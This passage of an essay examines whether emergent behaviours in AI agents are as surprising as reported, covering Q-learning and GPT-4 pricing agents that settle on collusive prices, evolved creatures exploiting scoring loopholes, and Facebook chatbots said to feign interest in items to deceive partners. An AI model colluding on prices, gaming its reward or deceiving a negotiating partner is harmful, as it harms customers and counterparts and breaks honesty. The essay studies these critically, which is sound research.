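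The outcome depended on how the sellers updated their estimates. A seller that updated only its estimate for the price it had charged, as in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, never learned what other prices would have earned. Two such sellers settled above the competitive level in all 1,000 runs, at a median price of 8.39. When both sellers could calculate what every price would have earned and updated all their estimates, they settled at 2.13 or lower.

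The first kind of seller gets stuck because it stops retesting its old estimates. Asker and colleagues started every estimate at a random value between 10 and 20, which is more than any price could earn. A seller therefore tries one price after another and earns less than it estimated each time. Suppose both sellers arrive at 8.39, where each earns half of 6.39, or about 3.20. Either could cut its price to 8.29 and earn 6.29, but it may have charged 8.29 earlier, when its rival was cheaper, and sold nothing. Each failure lowers the estimate by a tenth, so an estimate that starts at 15 falls below 3.20 after 15 failures. If both sellers' estimates for every other price are also below 3.20, they stay at 8.39 for good.

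Prices were much lower when Asker and colleagues gave the sellers one fact from economics, that raising a price never increases the quantity sold. The sellers could use this to correct some of their other estimates, and no pair then settled on a price above 3.84. More competition also lowered prices, and with five sellers only about 12% of runs ended above the competitive level.

Calvano and colleagues replied that Asker and colleagues' sellers had explored in an unsuitable way. In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), they distinguished genuine collusion, which depends on punishment, from spurious collusion, in which sellers miss a chance to earn more. They recreated the market with a cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2, and compared two kinds of exploration. Sellers without memory reached high prices again when they started with very high estimates and never chose at random. Sellers that started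 with neutral estimates and explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest allowed price above cost.

Sellers that explored by trying random prices earned more than 80% of monopoly profits and punished price cuts when they had a memory and put enough weight on future profits (a high enough γ). Calvano and colleagues concluded that their own sellers had learned genuine collusion, whereas inaccurate starting estimates had misled the sellers in Asker and colleagues' study.

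This reply is convincing for sellers that have no memory or care only about the present, but it doesn't show that the update rule is unimportant when sellers have a memory and care about the future. Asker and colleagues tested such sellers too, with γ at 0.95. The median price was 10 when sellers updated one estimate at a time and 6.25 when they updated all of them, while the highest competitive price was about 2.5. Updating every estimate therefore removed much of the increase, but not all of it. Calvano and colleagues rightly object that a seller needs information about the market to do this, so it no longer learns entirely by itself, but a real shop would presumably use such information if it had it.

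In one of their original robustness checks, in 2020, Calvano and colleagues used very high starting estimates instead of random exploration, and reported that the sellers learned to "collude almost perfectly". According to their later account, this kind of exploration can produce high prices without any punishment, so some of that collusion may have been spurious. The sellers did, however, have the memory and patience that genuine collusion requires.

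### How much exploration is enough?

Other researchers have traced high prices to sellers that explore too little. The economists Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated traders of a storable good, using battery operators as their example. The traders reached outcomes that looked collusive, which Abada and Lambin argued could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategies. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes similar work on algorithms that price competitively at full computing capacity but can reach high prices when their exploration is limited. These algorithms store too little information about past prices to make threats.

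More exploration can stop even Q-learning sellers from colluding. Two reviews, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), report a study in which sellers with a sufficiently high rate of random exploration did not collude. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, sellers tended to earn more when they explored extensively, but their exploration always faded, so they had almost stopped making random price cuts by the time they settled. A seller that keeps exploring heavily also keeps disrupting any arrangement with its rival. The amount of exploration and when it ends could therefore have opposite effects.

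Customers pay the high price whether the collusion is genuine or spurious, so the distinction matters less to them. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives a mathematical analysis in which Q-learning sellers can lock in high prices permanently without communicating or sharing data. It warns that a test that looks for punishment can miss such cases, so a regulator who relied on it alone could overlook harmful pricing. The test is still useful for finding out what the sellers learned.

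### Meeting a different seller

Firms don't usually train their pricing program together with their competitor's. Calvano and colleagues therefore paired trained sellers with new partners and turned off random exploration. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what the sellers had learned worked only with their old partner. As the sellers kept updating their estimates, the gain rose quickly. They settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, though at a somewhat lower gain.

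Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) focused on this problem in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*. They tested trained sellers in situations outside their training and found that collusion consistently broke down into competitive pricing. Collusion held up better when the researchers restricted the sellers' strategies, which kept each seller from adapting too closely to a single rival. The breakdown fits the initial drop in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. The later recovery in that experiment suggests that the breakdown may not last if sellers can keep learning, but a firm would have to accept poor results in the meantime.

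Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel go further in *Artificial Collusion*, first circulated in 2022. Tinbergen Institute's *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition* (2026) announced its publication in *Management Science* in June 2026. They accept that Q-learning can find collusive strategies, but say it does so too slowly to matter for the firm's objective. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, sellers with settings near the middle of the tested range took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.95, a profit earned 200 periods from now is worth less than a 28,000th of the same profit today. A firm that discounted profits at this rate would have no reason to wait for collusion.

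Den Boer and his co-authors also object that the competitors must all commit to the same algorithm, with the same settings and allowed prices, and start at the same moment, even though another pricing rule would outperform it. They think this much coordination suggests that the firms would first need an explicit cartel agreement. They see no reason yet for competition authorities to be very suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use them to carry out a cartel or write them with collusion in mind.

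Calvano and colleagues had already answered some of this. They found that profits start to rise long before the sellers' behaviour settles, and suggested that firms could do much of the training in simulation. They also found substantial collusion between sellers with different costs. But they acknowledged they had not tested sellers with different types of algorithm, and said coordination might be easier between algorithms of the same type.

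The objection about speed may not apply to newer algorithms. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested more advanced ones in the same simplified market, and some runs reached collusive prices much faster than Q-learning had. In those runs, each seller's strategy was a best response to the other's, so the high prices were not just a mistake. This happened in only a subset of runs, so fast collusion is possible but not the normal result.

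Data from real markets can't settle the question either. Asker and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by up to 38% where stations appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms. According to *Learning to Charge More*, the increase appeared only in markets with more than one station, which suggests that it was related to competition. But Calvano and colleagues note that such studies typically can't identify the mechanism. It is also unclear whether these stations used anything like Q-learning, which has no demonstrated importance in commercial pricing, according to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*.

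### Sellers that run on language models

A language model already contains a great deal of knowledge about business, so it doesn't need a million periods of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4-based sellers set prices in a market similar to Calvano and colleagues'. The sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude.

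The wording of the sellers' instructions affected how high their prices went. One version told sellers not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and another reminded them that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Sellers with the first version charged more, although both groups stayed above the competitive level. Neither version mentioned cooperation, and a manager could easily have written either. The researchers also found signs that the prospect of a price war led the sellers to avoid price cuts.

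The prompt here partly plays the role that starting estimates and exploration play in Q-learning. It makes some outcomes more likely than others without naming the outcome. The model's training, which the experimenter doesn't control, also influences the result. A language model's training text probably included accounts of price wars, so when the model avoids one it may be applying what it learned in training, whereas Calvano and colleagues' sellers had to learn punishment from their own profits.

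### What the settings leave unexplained

Calvano and colleagues' sellers learned to punish price cuts in run after run, without being instructed to or specifically rewarded for it. Critics have shown that changing the update rule, the exploration or the opponent can greatly reduce high prices or remove them. As in hide-and-seek, a result can recur from run to run and still depend on the design. Calvano and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of two settings, but the sellers updated one estimate at a time in all of them.

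There is no sign that Calvano and colleagues picked their settings to get high prices. They say they chose Q-learning because computer scientists often use it and because it has few settings, each with a clear economic meaning. Their checks, such as lowering γ, could also have contradicted their finding of collusion. This is a stronger defence than the game designers had, because existing economic theory predicted when punishment should stop working, and the sellers' behaviour mostly matched that prediction.

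The same theory makes it hard to call the main result unforeseen. Economists already knew that patient sellers who remember past prices can sustain high ones. The computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak reported high prices among Q-learning sellers in 2008. Legal scholars had warned about colluding algorithms by 2016, and the US Federal Trade Commission discussed the possibility at hearings in November 2018. The possibility was therefore well known, although none of these was a forecast with a probability, and some economists doubted that algorithms would learn to collude.

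The results that conflicted with theory were less famous. When Calvano and colleagues lowered γ below 0.35, the profit gain rose slightly instead of continuing to fall. They called this "perhaps surprising" and suggested that γ also affects how quickly the algorithm learns. Prices departed from theory much more in Asker and colleagues' simulations, where sellers had no memory and ignored future profits. An economist who knew only the rules of that market would have confidently predicted a price just above 2. Learning that every estimate started too high, and that sellers corrected only one estimate at a time, would have given them good reason to doubt that prediction.

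## Are the published runs typical?

Calvano and colleagues ran their main pricing experiment 1,000 times and reported averages over all the runs, so readers know that high prices were the normal outcome. The game results are harder to judge. In one run, Bansal and colleagues saw a sumo wrestler learn to charge and its opponent learn to step aside, but that doesn't show whether other runs went the same way.

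A published behaviour can be atypical because researchers chose which runs to show, revised the environment until something interesting appeared, or published only the projects that worked. Repeating an experiment with new seeds can reveal a flattering choice of runs, since the behaviour will appear less often than the paper suggested, but not revisions or unpublished failures. If a laboratory tries a dozen arenas and publishes the one where agents build something, repeat runs in that arena may well produce the same behaviour every time.

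### What a few runs can show

If a behaviour arises in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a behaviour that arises in 10% of runs, 20 runs give

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 1 − 0.12 = 0.88

which is where the 88% chance in the tag game came from. There is even a 32% chance that three or more of the 20 runs will show the behaviour. If a researcher published three of those and left out the rest, readers would see a behaviour that never failed to appear. Had the researcher trained only three times, the chance of three successes would have been one in 1,000.

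Now suppose that a paper reports every run, and that all three runs showed the behaviour. To find out how rare the behaviour could still be, one looks for the frequency at which three successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

p³ = 0.05, so p = 0.37

If a behaviour appears in all three runs, the number OpenAI reported for the main hide-and-seek game, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its frequency is little more than a third. OpenAI's altered versions of the game add some evidence. By the same arithmetic, a behaviour that appears in none of three runs could still occur in up to 63% of runs, so an ablation with three seeds can easily miss a behaviour that has only become less common.

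| Runs | Chance of seeing a 10% behaviour at least once | Lower bound on frequency if every run shows the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 0.37 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.74 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.86 |
| 29 | 95% | 0.90 |

The lower bounds hold only if nobody chose the runs for their results.

The first formula also works if n counts environments or laboratories instead of runs. If 20 laboratories each have a 10% chance of a striking result, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them gets it. That laboratory can report all its runs honestly and still give a misleading picture of what such experiments usually produce.

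### How Sims chose his creatures

In 1994 Karl Sims published simulated creatures whose bodies of connected blocks evolved together with the networks that controlled them. On his web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims describes the creatures in his well-known video as the results of "many independent simulations".

Sims ran many separate populations because the creatures in one population tended to become alike, while different populations could evolve completely different ways of moving. He typically bred 300 creatures at a time for 50 to 100 generations, keeping the best fifth of each generation. He then inspected the most successful creatures from each population and published pictures of a selection, which he said were meant to show variety. Readers can't tell from them how often each kind of creature evolved, because he gave neither the number of populations nor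 the share that produced each kind.

His written account gives a rough idea of the ordinary results. Selection for swimming produced many simple paddlers and tail-waggers, but only a few creatures that pulled themselves along with specialised limbs. Many of the land creatures just shuffled or hobbled. Jumping produced less variety than swimming or walking, and some creatures bred to follow a light failed to turn towards it from some positions.

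In a second project, also from 1994, pairs of creatures competed for control of a cube. Some populations found a fairly successful strategy within 10 or 20 generations, while others took many generations to reach the cube at all. Sims plotted four evolutions in which two species competed, and in one of them the weaker species never found an effective way to counter the stronger. He also reported that most creatures did much the same thing whatever their opponent did. He then collected the best creatures and had them compete again.

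Sims was equally open about choosing a training method for its interesting results. He tried several ways of pairing the competitors, judged the outcomes subjectively, and settled on one in which every creature faced the best opponent from the previous generation. He used this method in his later evolutions, so even a complete set of videos from them would not have shown what the other methods usually produced.

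### Revisions that remove surprises and revisions that add them

Sims also had to change his test for walking. He first scored land creatures by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve limbs or snake-like movements. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the creatures instead became tall and rigid and fell over, and some turned somersaults to travel farther. Sims then let each creature settle into a stable position before he started scoring it, which eliminated this unexpected behaviour. His web page links to a separate video of "bloopers" that shows some of the unexpected ways his creatures cheated.

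Other revisions have led to new surprises. Krcah, who built on Sims's work, bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some creatures scored well by growing into motionless towers. To close this loophole, he instead scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, which a tower could not raise by standing still. Some of the new creatures seemed to jump nearly ten times better than before. Each had a heavy head on a long pole. It kicked off, toppled head first and swung its foot into the air, which raised the lowest block a long way without a jump.

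A researcher who revises an environment many times has many chances to see something unexpected, even if every revision is meant to prevent surprises. The researcher also decides which discoveries to keep. The developers of NERO, a 2005 video game in which robots evolve during play, found during development that the robots could wiggle their way up vertical walls. They fixed the flaw in the game engine, so players of the finished game never saw the behaviour. OpenAI, by contrast, left box surfing in its game.

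Interesting behaviour can appear without long tinkering. Lehman and colleagues also describe Tierra, a 1990 system in which small computer programs copy themselves and compete for processing time. Its creator, Tom Ray, expected to spend perhaps years adjusting it before anything interesting happened. Instead, parasites that borrowed other programs' copying instructions, and programs that resisted them, appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing. This is good evidence that Ray didn't keep changing the system until he liked the result. However, he had designed its instructions with evolution in mind, so his success doesn't show that most such systems would produce parasites.

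These stories show that researchers revise their environments and that revisions can change which surprising behaviours remain, but not how many versions a typical project goes through.

### Where the anecdotes came from

Lehman and colleagues collected their stories by sending a call to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution (evolution carried out in software). They received 90 submissions and selected from them to produce what they call a "greatest hits" collection of 32 anecdotes, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author.

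They say that most results of this kind had never appeared in print, and they give three main reasons:

- Surprise is a subjective experience, which many researchers think has no place in a scientific paper.
- The surprising behaviour often had nothing to do with the research question, or got in the way of answering it.
- Papers by convention "report the final successful experiments as if they were all that were performed", and reviewers often punish authors who depart from this.

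The first two reasons make it likely that papers report fewer surprises than researchers meet. A laboratory that studies memory, for example, will usually treat an agent that cheats on a memory test as a fault to repair. One team in the collection trained networks to learn which items were food and which were poison, and found that the best networks ignored the items because food and poison always alternated. The team randomised the order and went on with the study it had planned. Because of the third reason, even a paper about a surprise may give a false impression of how the work went.

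Researchers may also miss a surprise because they average over it. Researchers using Avida, another system of self-copying programs, submitted a paper whose reviewers noticed that some of the data fell into two groups. In one group the programs had stayed close to their original length of 50 instructions, while in the other they had grown to about twice that. A copying error had duplicated the whole program, which nobody had intended to be possible. If the populations had been split evenly between the two groups, the average length would have been about 75 instructions, which was typical of neither group. Reporting the average over all runs would have avoided favouring some runs over others, but it would still have hidden the duplication.

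The collection is strong evidence that surprises occur in many different systems, since the researchers supplied the accounts themselves, but much weaker evidence of how often they occur. Lehman and colleagues say their anecdotes show "how common and widespread such surprising results are in practice". "Widespread" seems fair, but showing that surprises are common would require counting the experiments that surprised nobody, which a call for good stories can't do. Lehman and colleagues suggest that future work could survey researchers on how often they are surprised.

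A few of the anecdotes include frequencies. In one Avida experiment, about half of the repeated populations evolved the ability to tell whether two numbers were equal, the most complex logical task in the environment. The successful programs each did it differently, using between 17 and 43 instructions. Someone could therefore have predicted the ability fairly well without being able to predict any of the programs. In another experiment, programs followed a trail of nutrients but had no way to sense where it ended. The designers expected the best of them to go one step past the end. In one run, a program evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. That run shows the trick was possible, but is little help in predicting what would have happened in the next one.

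### What audits of reinforcement learning have found

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied their own reporting for about a decade, mostly to find out whether one algorithm really beats another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, by Henderson and colleagues, showed how much the results from two groups of five seeds can differ and named papers that had averaged fewer than five runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson's group reviewed, including its own, used five seeds or fewer. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues found that the usual handful of runs was not enough to account for chance variation. They recommended reporting a range of uncertainty along with an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores.

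*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) published between 2016 and 2022. A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty, and about 40% of those from 2021 had no ablation of any kind. Most used few training runs, with no clear standard for how many. The review also compared the results that different papers reported for the same popular algorithm on the same task. These still disagreed after allowing for the version of the game, the length of training and every other detail the papers mentioned, so unreported details must have caused some of the disagreement.

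They also tested how much the choice of tasks could change the results. An earlier team had compared four algorithms on 14 maps of a combat game based on StarCraft, with five runs of each algorithm per map, and published all its data. On the full set of maps, an algorithm called QMIX did better than one called VDN. Gorsane and colleagues then kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, which is a common kind of selection. QMIX's advantage disappeared, and VDN now seemed to need less experience to learn, although they had not changed or left out any runs on those six maps. There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, so a researcher who chooses after seeing the results has a lot of freedom. The test doesn't show how many researchers have done this.

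Gorsane and colleagues propose ten independent training runs for every algorithm and a fixed set of tasks chosen by the environment's designers. One of their measures uses the best policy that training produced, on the grounds that researchers usually keep that policy. This makes sense for comparing algorithms, but it would be the wrong way to decide whether a behaviour is typical, because a strategy that appears in the best policy might be missing from most of the others.

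The most recent paper-by-paper audit of multi-agent work seems to be *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024), on agents that learn from recorded data instead of by acting. The papers it covers most often used five random seeds, and at least one didn't report how many it used. Some claimed that an algorithm was superior only because it had the highest average. Later work has tended to rerun experiments rather than audit papers. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) tested well-known methods on a wider range of cooperative tasks and found that leading methods could do worse than older standard ones.

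Two publications from 2026 put numbers on the problem of small samples. *CRAX* (2026), a set of test environments for safe reinforcement learning, measures how far the 95% confidence interval extends on either side of an average score. With two seeds, it extended by about 90% of the average, falling to 40% with three seeds and 22% with five. Even with ten, it was still about 30% on the hardest tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for models that have already been through earlier training, works out how many seeds a comparison needs. With the usual thresholds (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the standard formula is approximately

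n = 15.7 × σ²/Δ²

where n is the number of seeds for each method, σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference one wants to detect. With a σ of 0.05, a difference of five percentage points needs 16 seeds per method, and a difference of two points needs 99. The guide says that "almost nobody" runs that many, which is plausible but not based on a count.

None of this work measures how often agents develop a particular strategy. A team could estimate an average score precisely from 100 seeds without noticing that the agents had reached it using two different strategies. The audits are still relevant to the famous behaviours because they show that small samples and missing details have been normal in the field, though they don't show that the teams behind those behaviours hid contrary runs.

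### Failures that no paper records

Audits of published papers also can't count projects that never led to a paper. Lehman and colleagues give one example of a project that ended early. William Punch and a group of physicists used simulated evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The program put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' model did not forbid. After they corrected the model, the program found a way to break another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. We know about this project because someone submitted it as an anecdote, and a project that failed for a duller reason is unlikely to have been selected.

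In another project, Carole Knibbe and Guillaume Beslon built a simulation called Aevol to study the order of genes, but none of their promising early results held up. Knibbe ran into a colleague in a corridor and mentioned that the only clear pattern was a link between mutation rate and genome size, including the size of the non-coding parts. She thought this trivial, but he told her it was a scoop, and it opened a new line of research. Without that conversation, the unexpected result might have gone unpublished along with the failed ones.

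Lehman and colleagues do not count the failed runs or abandoned projects behind their anecdotes, and the audits described above do not count them for reinforcement learning, so the share of multi-agent projects that produce a striking behaviour is unknown. Leaving failures unpublished would make striking behaviour look more common than it is, while fixing it as a bug or ignoring it as an oddity would make it look rarer. Without counts, researchers cannot tell which effect is larger.

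### What a paper should report

Current advice on reporting covers part of what readers need. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, asks authors to state the number of runs, the seeds, the hardware and how they tuned their settings, and to release their code. Its minimum list doesn't mention abandoned runs or earlier versions of the environment. A paper that claims an emergent behaviour should also give:

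- the number of runs the researchers started;
- the number they abandoned, and why;
- the versions of the environment they tried, and what the agents did in each;
- the share of runs that showed the behaviour, with the rule for deciding whether a run counts.

Suppose researchers working on the tag game start 24 runs, stop four because the runner seems stuck, and find that the runner blocks the doorway in 14 of the other 20. That is 70% of the completed runs, but only 58% of all runs if the four stopped runs would never have produced this behaviour. Now suppose this was the fifth version of the game, and no runner blocked the doorway in the first four, where the box started farther away. The share for the fifth version is still correct, but the list of versions shows that the behaviour depends on where the box starts.

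Such records take little effort to keep, since the researchers have to set up every run and every version anyway. Extra runs are more demanding, though perhaps less so than they used to be. Shacklett and colleagues estimate that one graphics card could train agents through the whole hide-and-seek sequence in about a day and a half, so 29 runs would take it about six weeks. If box surfing appeared in all 29, it would very probably occur in at least 90% of such runs in general.

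A list of versions would also help show what the designers had already seen. If runners had blocked the doorway in the third version of the tag game, its designers could hardly claim that the same behaviour surprised them in the fifth.

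## How does later description make a behaviour look more surprising?

Even a researcher who reports every run and every version of an environment has to choose words for what the agents did. The measurements are often simple counts, such as how often an agent took a certain action, but researchers tend to describe them in words from human life, which suggest motives and plans that nobody measured. Two projects from 2017, a game about collecting apples and an experiment with negotiating chatbots, are documented well enough to compare the words with the measurements.

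### From a beam to aggression

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind designed Gathering, a game in which two agents collect apples on a grid, to study when learning agents cooperate (*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2017). Each apple is worth 1 point and reappears some time after an agent takes it. An agent can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove an agent from the game for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses points for a hit.

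Leibo and colleagues divided the number of times agents fired the beam by the time both players were in the game, and called this rate "aggressiveness". After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often if apples came back slowly or if a hit removed the rival for longer.

The rules explain this fairly easily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one apple appears every ten steps and the players share them equally. If one player removes the other for 50 steps, it gets five apples instead of two and a half. The beam is therefore worth using if the player loses less than two and a half apples by aiming it. But if apples come back faster than one player can collect them, removing the rival gains nothing. Leibo and colleagues say they wanted to test whether scarce apples would lead to conflict, so they had considered this outcome possible.

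Calling the firing rate "aggressiveness" implies that the player is aiming at its rival, but the rate also counts shots that hit nothing. A player that picked its actions at random would fire in one step out of eight and score about 0.125 while ignoring its rival. Leibo and colleagues describe an aggressive policy as one with frequent attempts to tag a rival, and "attempts" also implies aiming. They do have some indirect evidence of aiming, because agents with larger neural networks fired more. They explain this by saying that targeting a moving opponent is harder to learn than picking up apples.

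In February 2017 the news site ScienceAlert reported that Google's new AI had learned to become "highly aggressive" in stressful situations. The researchers did use the phrase "highly aggressive", but they didn't describe the situations as stressful. The headline also suggests that agents turn on each other when food runs short, whereas Leibo and colleagues trained agents separately at each level of scarcity and compared them afterwards.

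The same paper also includes Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves hunt prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught. Agents with larger networks cooperated more in this game, because hunting together was the harder skill. A reader who knew only about Gathering might instead conclude that more capable agents are more aggressive.

One way to check how much a label adds to the surprise is to describe the same results in different terms. If the beam were called a pause button and the apples were called tokens, the finding would be that players pause their rivals more often when tokens are scarce and pauses are long, which few people would find surprising.

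### The chatbots' "own language"

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained chatbots at Facebook to negotiate in pairs over how to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each chatbot had its own point values for the items, totalling 10, and could not see its partner's. Its reward was the value of the items it got, or zero if the two failed to agree. The chatbots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised negotiating to earn more points.

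In some early experiments, both chatbots kept learning as they practised, and their reward did not depend on using English. One chatbot wrote "i can i i everything else". A word only had to work with one partner. If a chatbot repeated a word to ask for more copies of an item, and its partner learned to respond correctly, both could score well without returning to normal English. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, gave the example of saying "the" five times to mean five copies.

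The researchers wanted chatbots that could negotiate with people, so they stopped one chatbot from learning and had the other negotiate with this fixed imitator of humans. They also updated the learning chatbot on the human dialogues after every four updates based on points. Its language still moved slightly away from the human examples. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on human messages. Lewis and colleagues point out that the difference may partly reflect new bargaining choices rather than worse English.

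Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that the drift was "not important or particularly surprising". He was speaking after many alarming headlines and had an obvious reason to play it down. But the paper, published before the headlines, mentions other projects in which agents invented languages. According to Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), Batra also wrote that research on such languages went back decades.

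In *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own Language Unfolded*, Sneha (2017) traced how the press changed the story. On 14 July the technology site Co.Design published an exchange between two of the chatbots and reported that Facebook had chosen to require plain English. About two weeks later, other sites reused the exchange in stories saying that Facebook had shut the system down. Many Indian outlets took the story from a news agency that cited Tech Times, which had linked to the site Inquisitr. Fortune (2026) quotes the Telegraph's headline, "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) now carries a correction saying that the researchers had not been afraid of the results, but its headline still includes "shut down".

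Lewis confirmed that the team had stopped some experiments, so the press mainly added fear. Facebook's own spokesperson also described the systems as "creating their own language", telling eWEEK for *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* that the researchers had made them stop because this was not what they had set out to study.

### Learning to bluff

The chatbots' bargaining apparently surprised the researchers more. Pacific Standard's *Art(ificial Mastery) of the Deal* describes them as surprised, even excited, that the chatbots had learned to bluff. In the paper's example, a chatbot scores 5 points for each of two hats and nothing for the books or ball. It first offers the ball in exchange for everything else. When its human partner refuses, it asks for only the hats and gets all 10 points.

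Lewis and colleagues say that the chatbot's initial interest in the worthless books let it compromise later, and that their agents had "learnt to deceive". International Business Times UK went a little further in *Facebook taught AI to negotiate, compromise like humans*, writing that the bots had "actually learned to lie".

This opening offer has a simpler explanation, which doesn't require the chatbot to have any strategy of misleading its partner about what it valued. Before each message, the chatbot generated 10 candidates, simulated five possible continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the candidate with the highest average score. Asking for "everything else" would get it the hats if the partner agreed, and getting the books as well would do it no harm.

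To distinguish bluffing from careless demands, the researchers could have counted how often the chatbots asked for worthless items, compared this with chatbots that only imitated people, and tested whether such requests led to better deals. They report "numerous cases" of feigned interest but no count. They do give figures for their claim that their most successful chatbots negotiated harder. Conversations between these chatbots and people lasted 7.2 turns on average, against 5.3 for the imitators. But these chatbots also tended to repeat the same demand in different words, which can also lengthen a negotiation but is less impressive than bargaining harder.

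### Did the messages mean anything?

Calling the chatbots' messages a language raises a similar problem. The linguist Mark Liberman wrote on Language Log that it isn't up to linguists to decide how people use the word "language". But we can still ask which features of human language a set of messages has, and other researchers have tested for two of them.

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge "Naturally" in Multi-Agent Dialog*, looked for compositional language, in which the meaning of a message depends on the meanings of its parts, as in "red square". An answering agent saw an object with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles (64 possible objects), and a questioning agent had to find out two of these attributes.

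With a large vocabulary, the agents could succeed in training by giving each object its own symbol, which made the questions unnecessary. Such a code does not work for objects the agents have never seen. A code with a separate symbol for each colour, shape and style needs only 12 symbols for the answers, or four if the attribute is already clear from the question. The agents developed such a compositional code only when the researchers cut the vocabulary to a few symbols and removed the answering agent's memory of earlier questions. An observer could therefore have expected the agents to find a code that worked, but would have needed to know about these restrictions to expect one that resembled human language.

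In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) tested whether agents used the messages they received. They trained agents on simple games in which each player chose an action and could send messages. In some cases an agent's messages revealed its next action and so looked like announcements, but they had no effect on the other agent. Lowe and colleagues therefore distinguish positive signalling, where messages carry information about the sender, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does.

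Fortune translates "i i can i i i everything else", from the famous exchange between Facebook's chatbots, as "I'll have three, and you have everything else". That may be right, but repeating words is also a common fault in programs that generate text. One could test the translation by adding or removing an "i" and checking whether the other chatbot responds as if the offer had changed. Facebook's researchers don't seem to have published such a test.

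### Names chosen after the results

In *HARKing* (1998), the psychologist Norbert Kerr named the practice of hypothesising after the results are known, in which researchers present an explanation suggested by their results as if they had held it beforehand. This usually makes a result look better predicted than it was. Researchers studying emergent behaviour can be tempted to do the opposite, because surprise attracts attention. A team that half expected a behaviour may describe it as unexpected.

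Lewis and colleagues' paper shows how hard it is to tell afterwards whether a behaviour was foreseen. Their description of the method points out that a deceptive message could earn a high reward, even though the people in their data were mostly honest. If they wrote this before the experiments, they had foreseen that bluffing was possible, which fits poorly with the surprise that Pacific Standard describes. But they may have added it later to explain what they had found.

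Choosing a label after seeing the behaviour also gives researchers more chances to find a striking one. Suppose someone watches a video of trained agents with 20 human ideas in mind, such as ambush, bluff or teamwork, and each idea has a 5% chance of loosely fitting something in the video by accident. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one idea fits is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Such a match would therefore be unremarkable, but a report that mentioned only the matching idea could make it look impressive.

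Dividing a training run into named stages involves similar choices. Suppose the share of tag games in which the runner blocks the doorway rises from 5% after 10,000 episodes to 20% after 20,000, 50% after 30,000, 80% after 40,000 and 95% after 50,000. A researcher who says blocking emerged once it appeared in half the games will date it to 30,000 episodes, while one who requires only a fifth will date it to 20,000. Blocking increased gradually through both points, but a chart with one block of colour for fleeing and another for blocking would suggest a sudden discovery. The number of stages can also be a matter of choice. The Madrona team counted seven in hide-and-seek, where OpenAI counted six.

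Named stages can still describe something real. Seekers in hide-and-seek had little use for ramps until the hiders had built forts, so the order of those stages was not arbitrary. If researchers publish the full curve and fix the threshold for each stage before training, readers can judge whether the stages are real. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues treated a policy as cooperative if its aggressiveness was below one threshold and as uncooperative if it was above another, and acknowledged that some policies might be neither.

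### Lessons from ape-language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. This sounds like an invented name for the swan, though she might have signed "water" for the water and "bird" for the bird. Without knowing how often she put unrelated signs together, nobody could say how impressive the combination was.

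Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to show that his chimpanzee Nim could use language, recorded and systematically analysed their interactions. He found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign sentence consisted of repeated requests for an orange, with no evidence of grammar.

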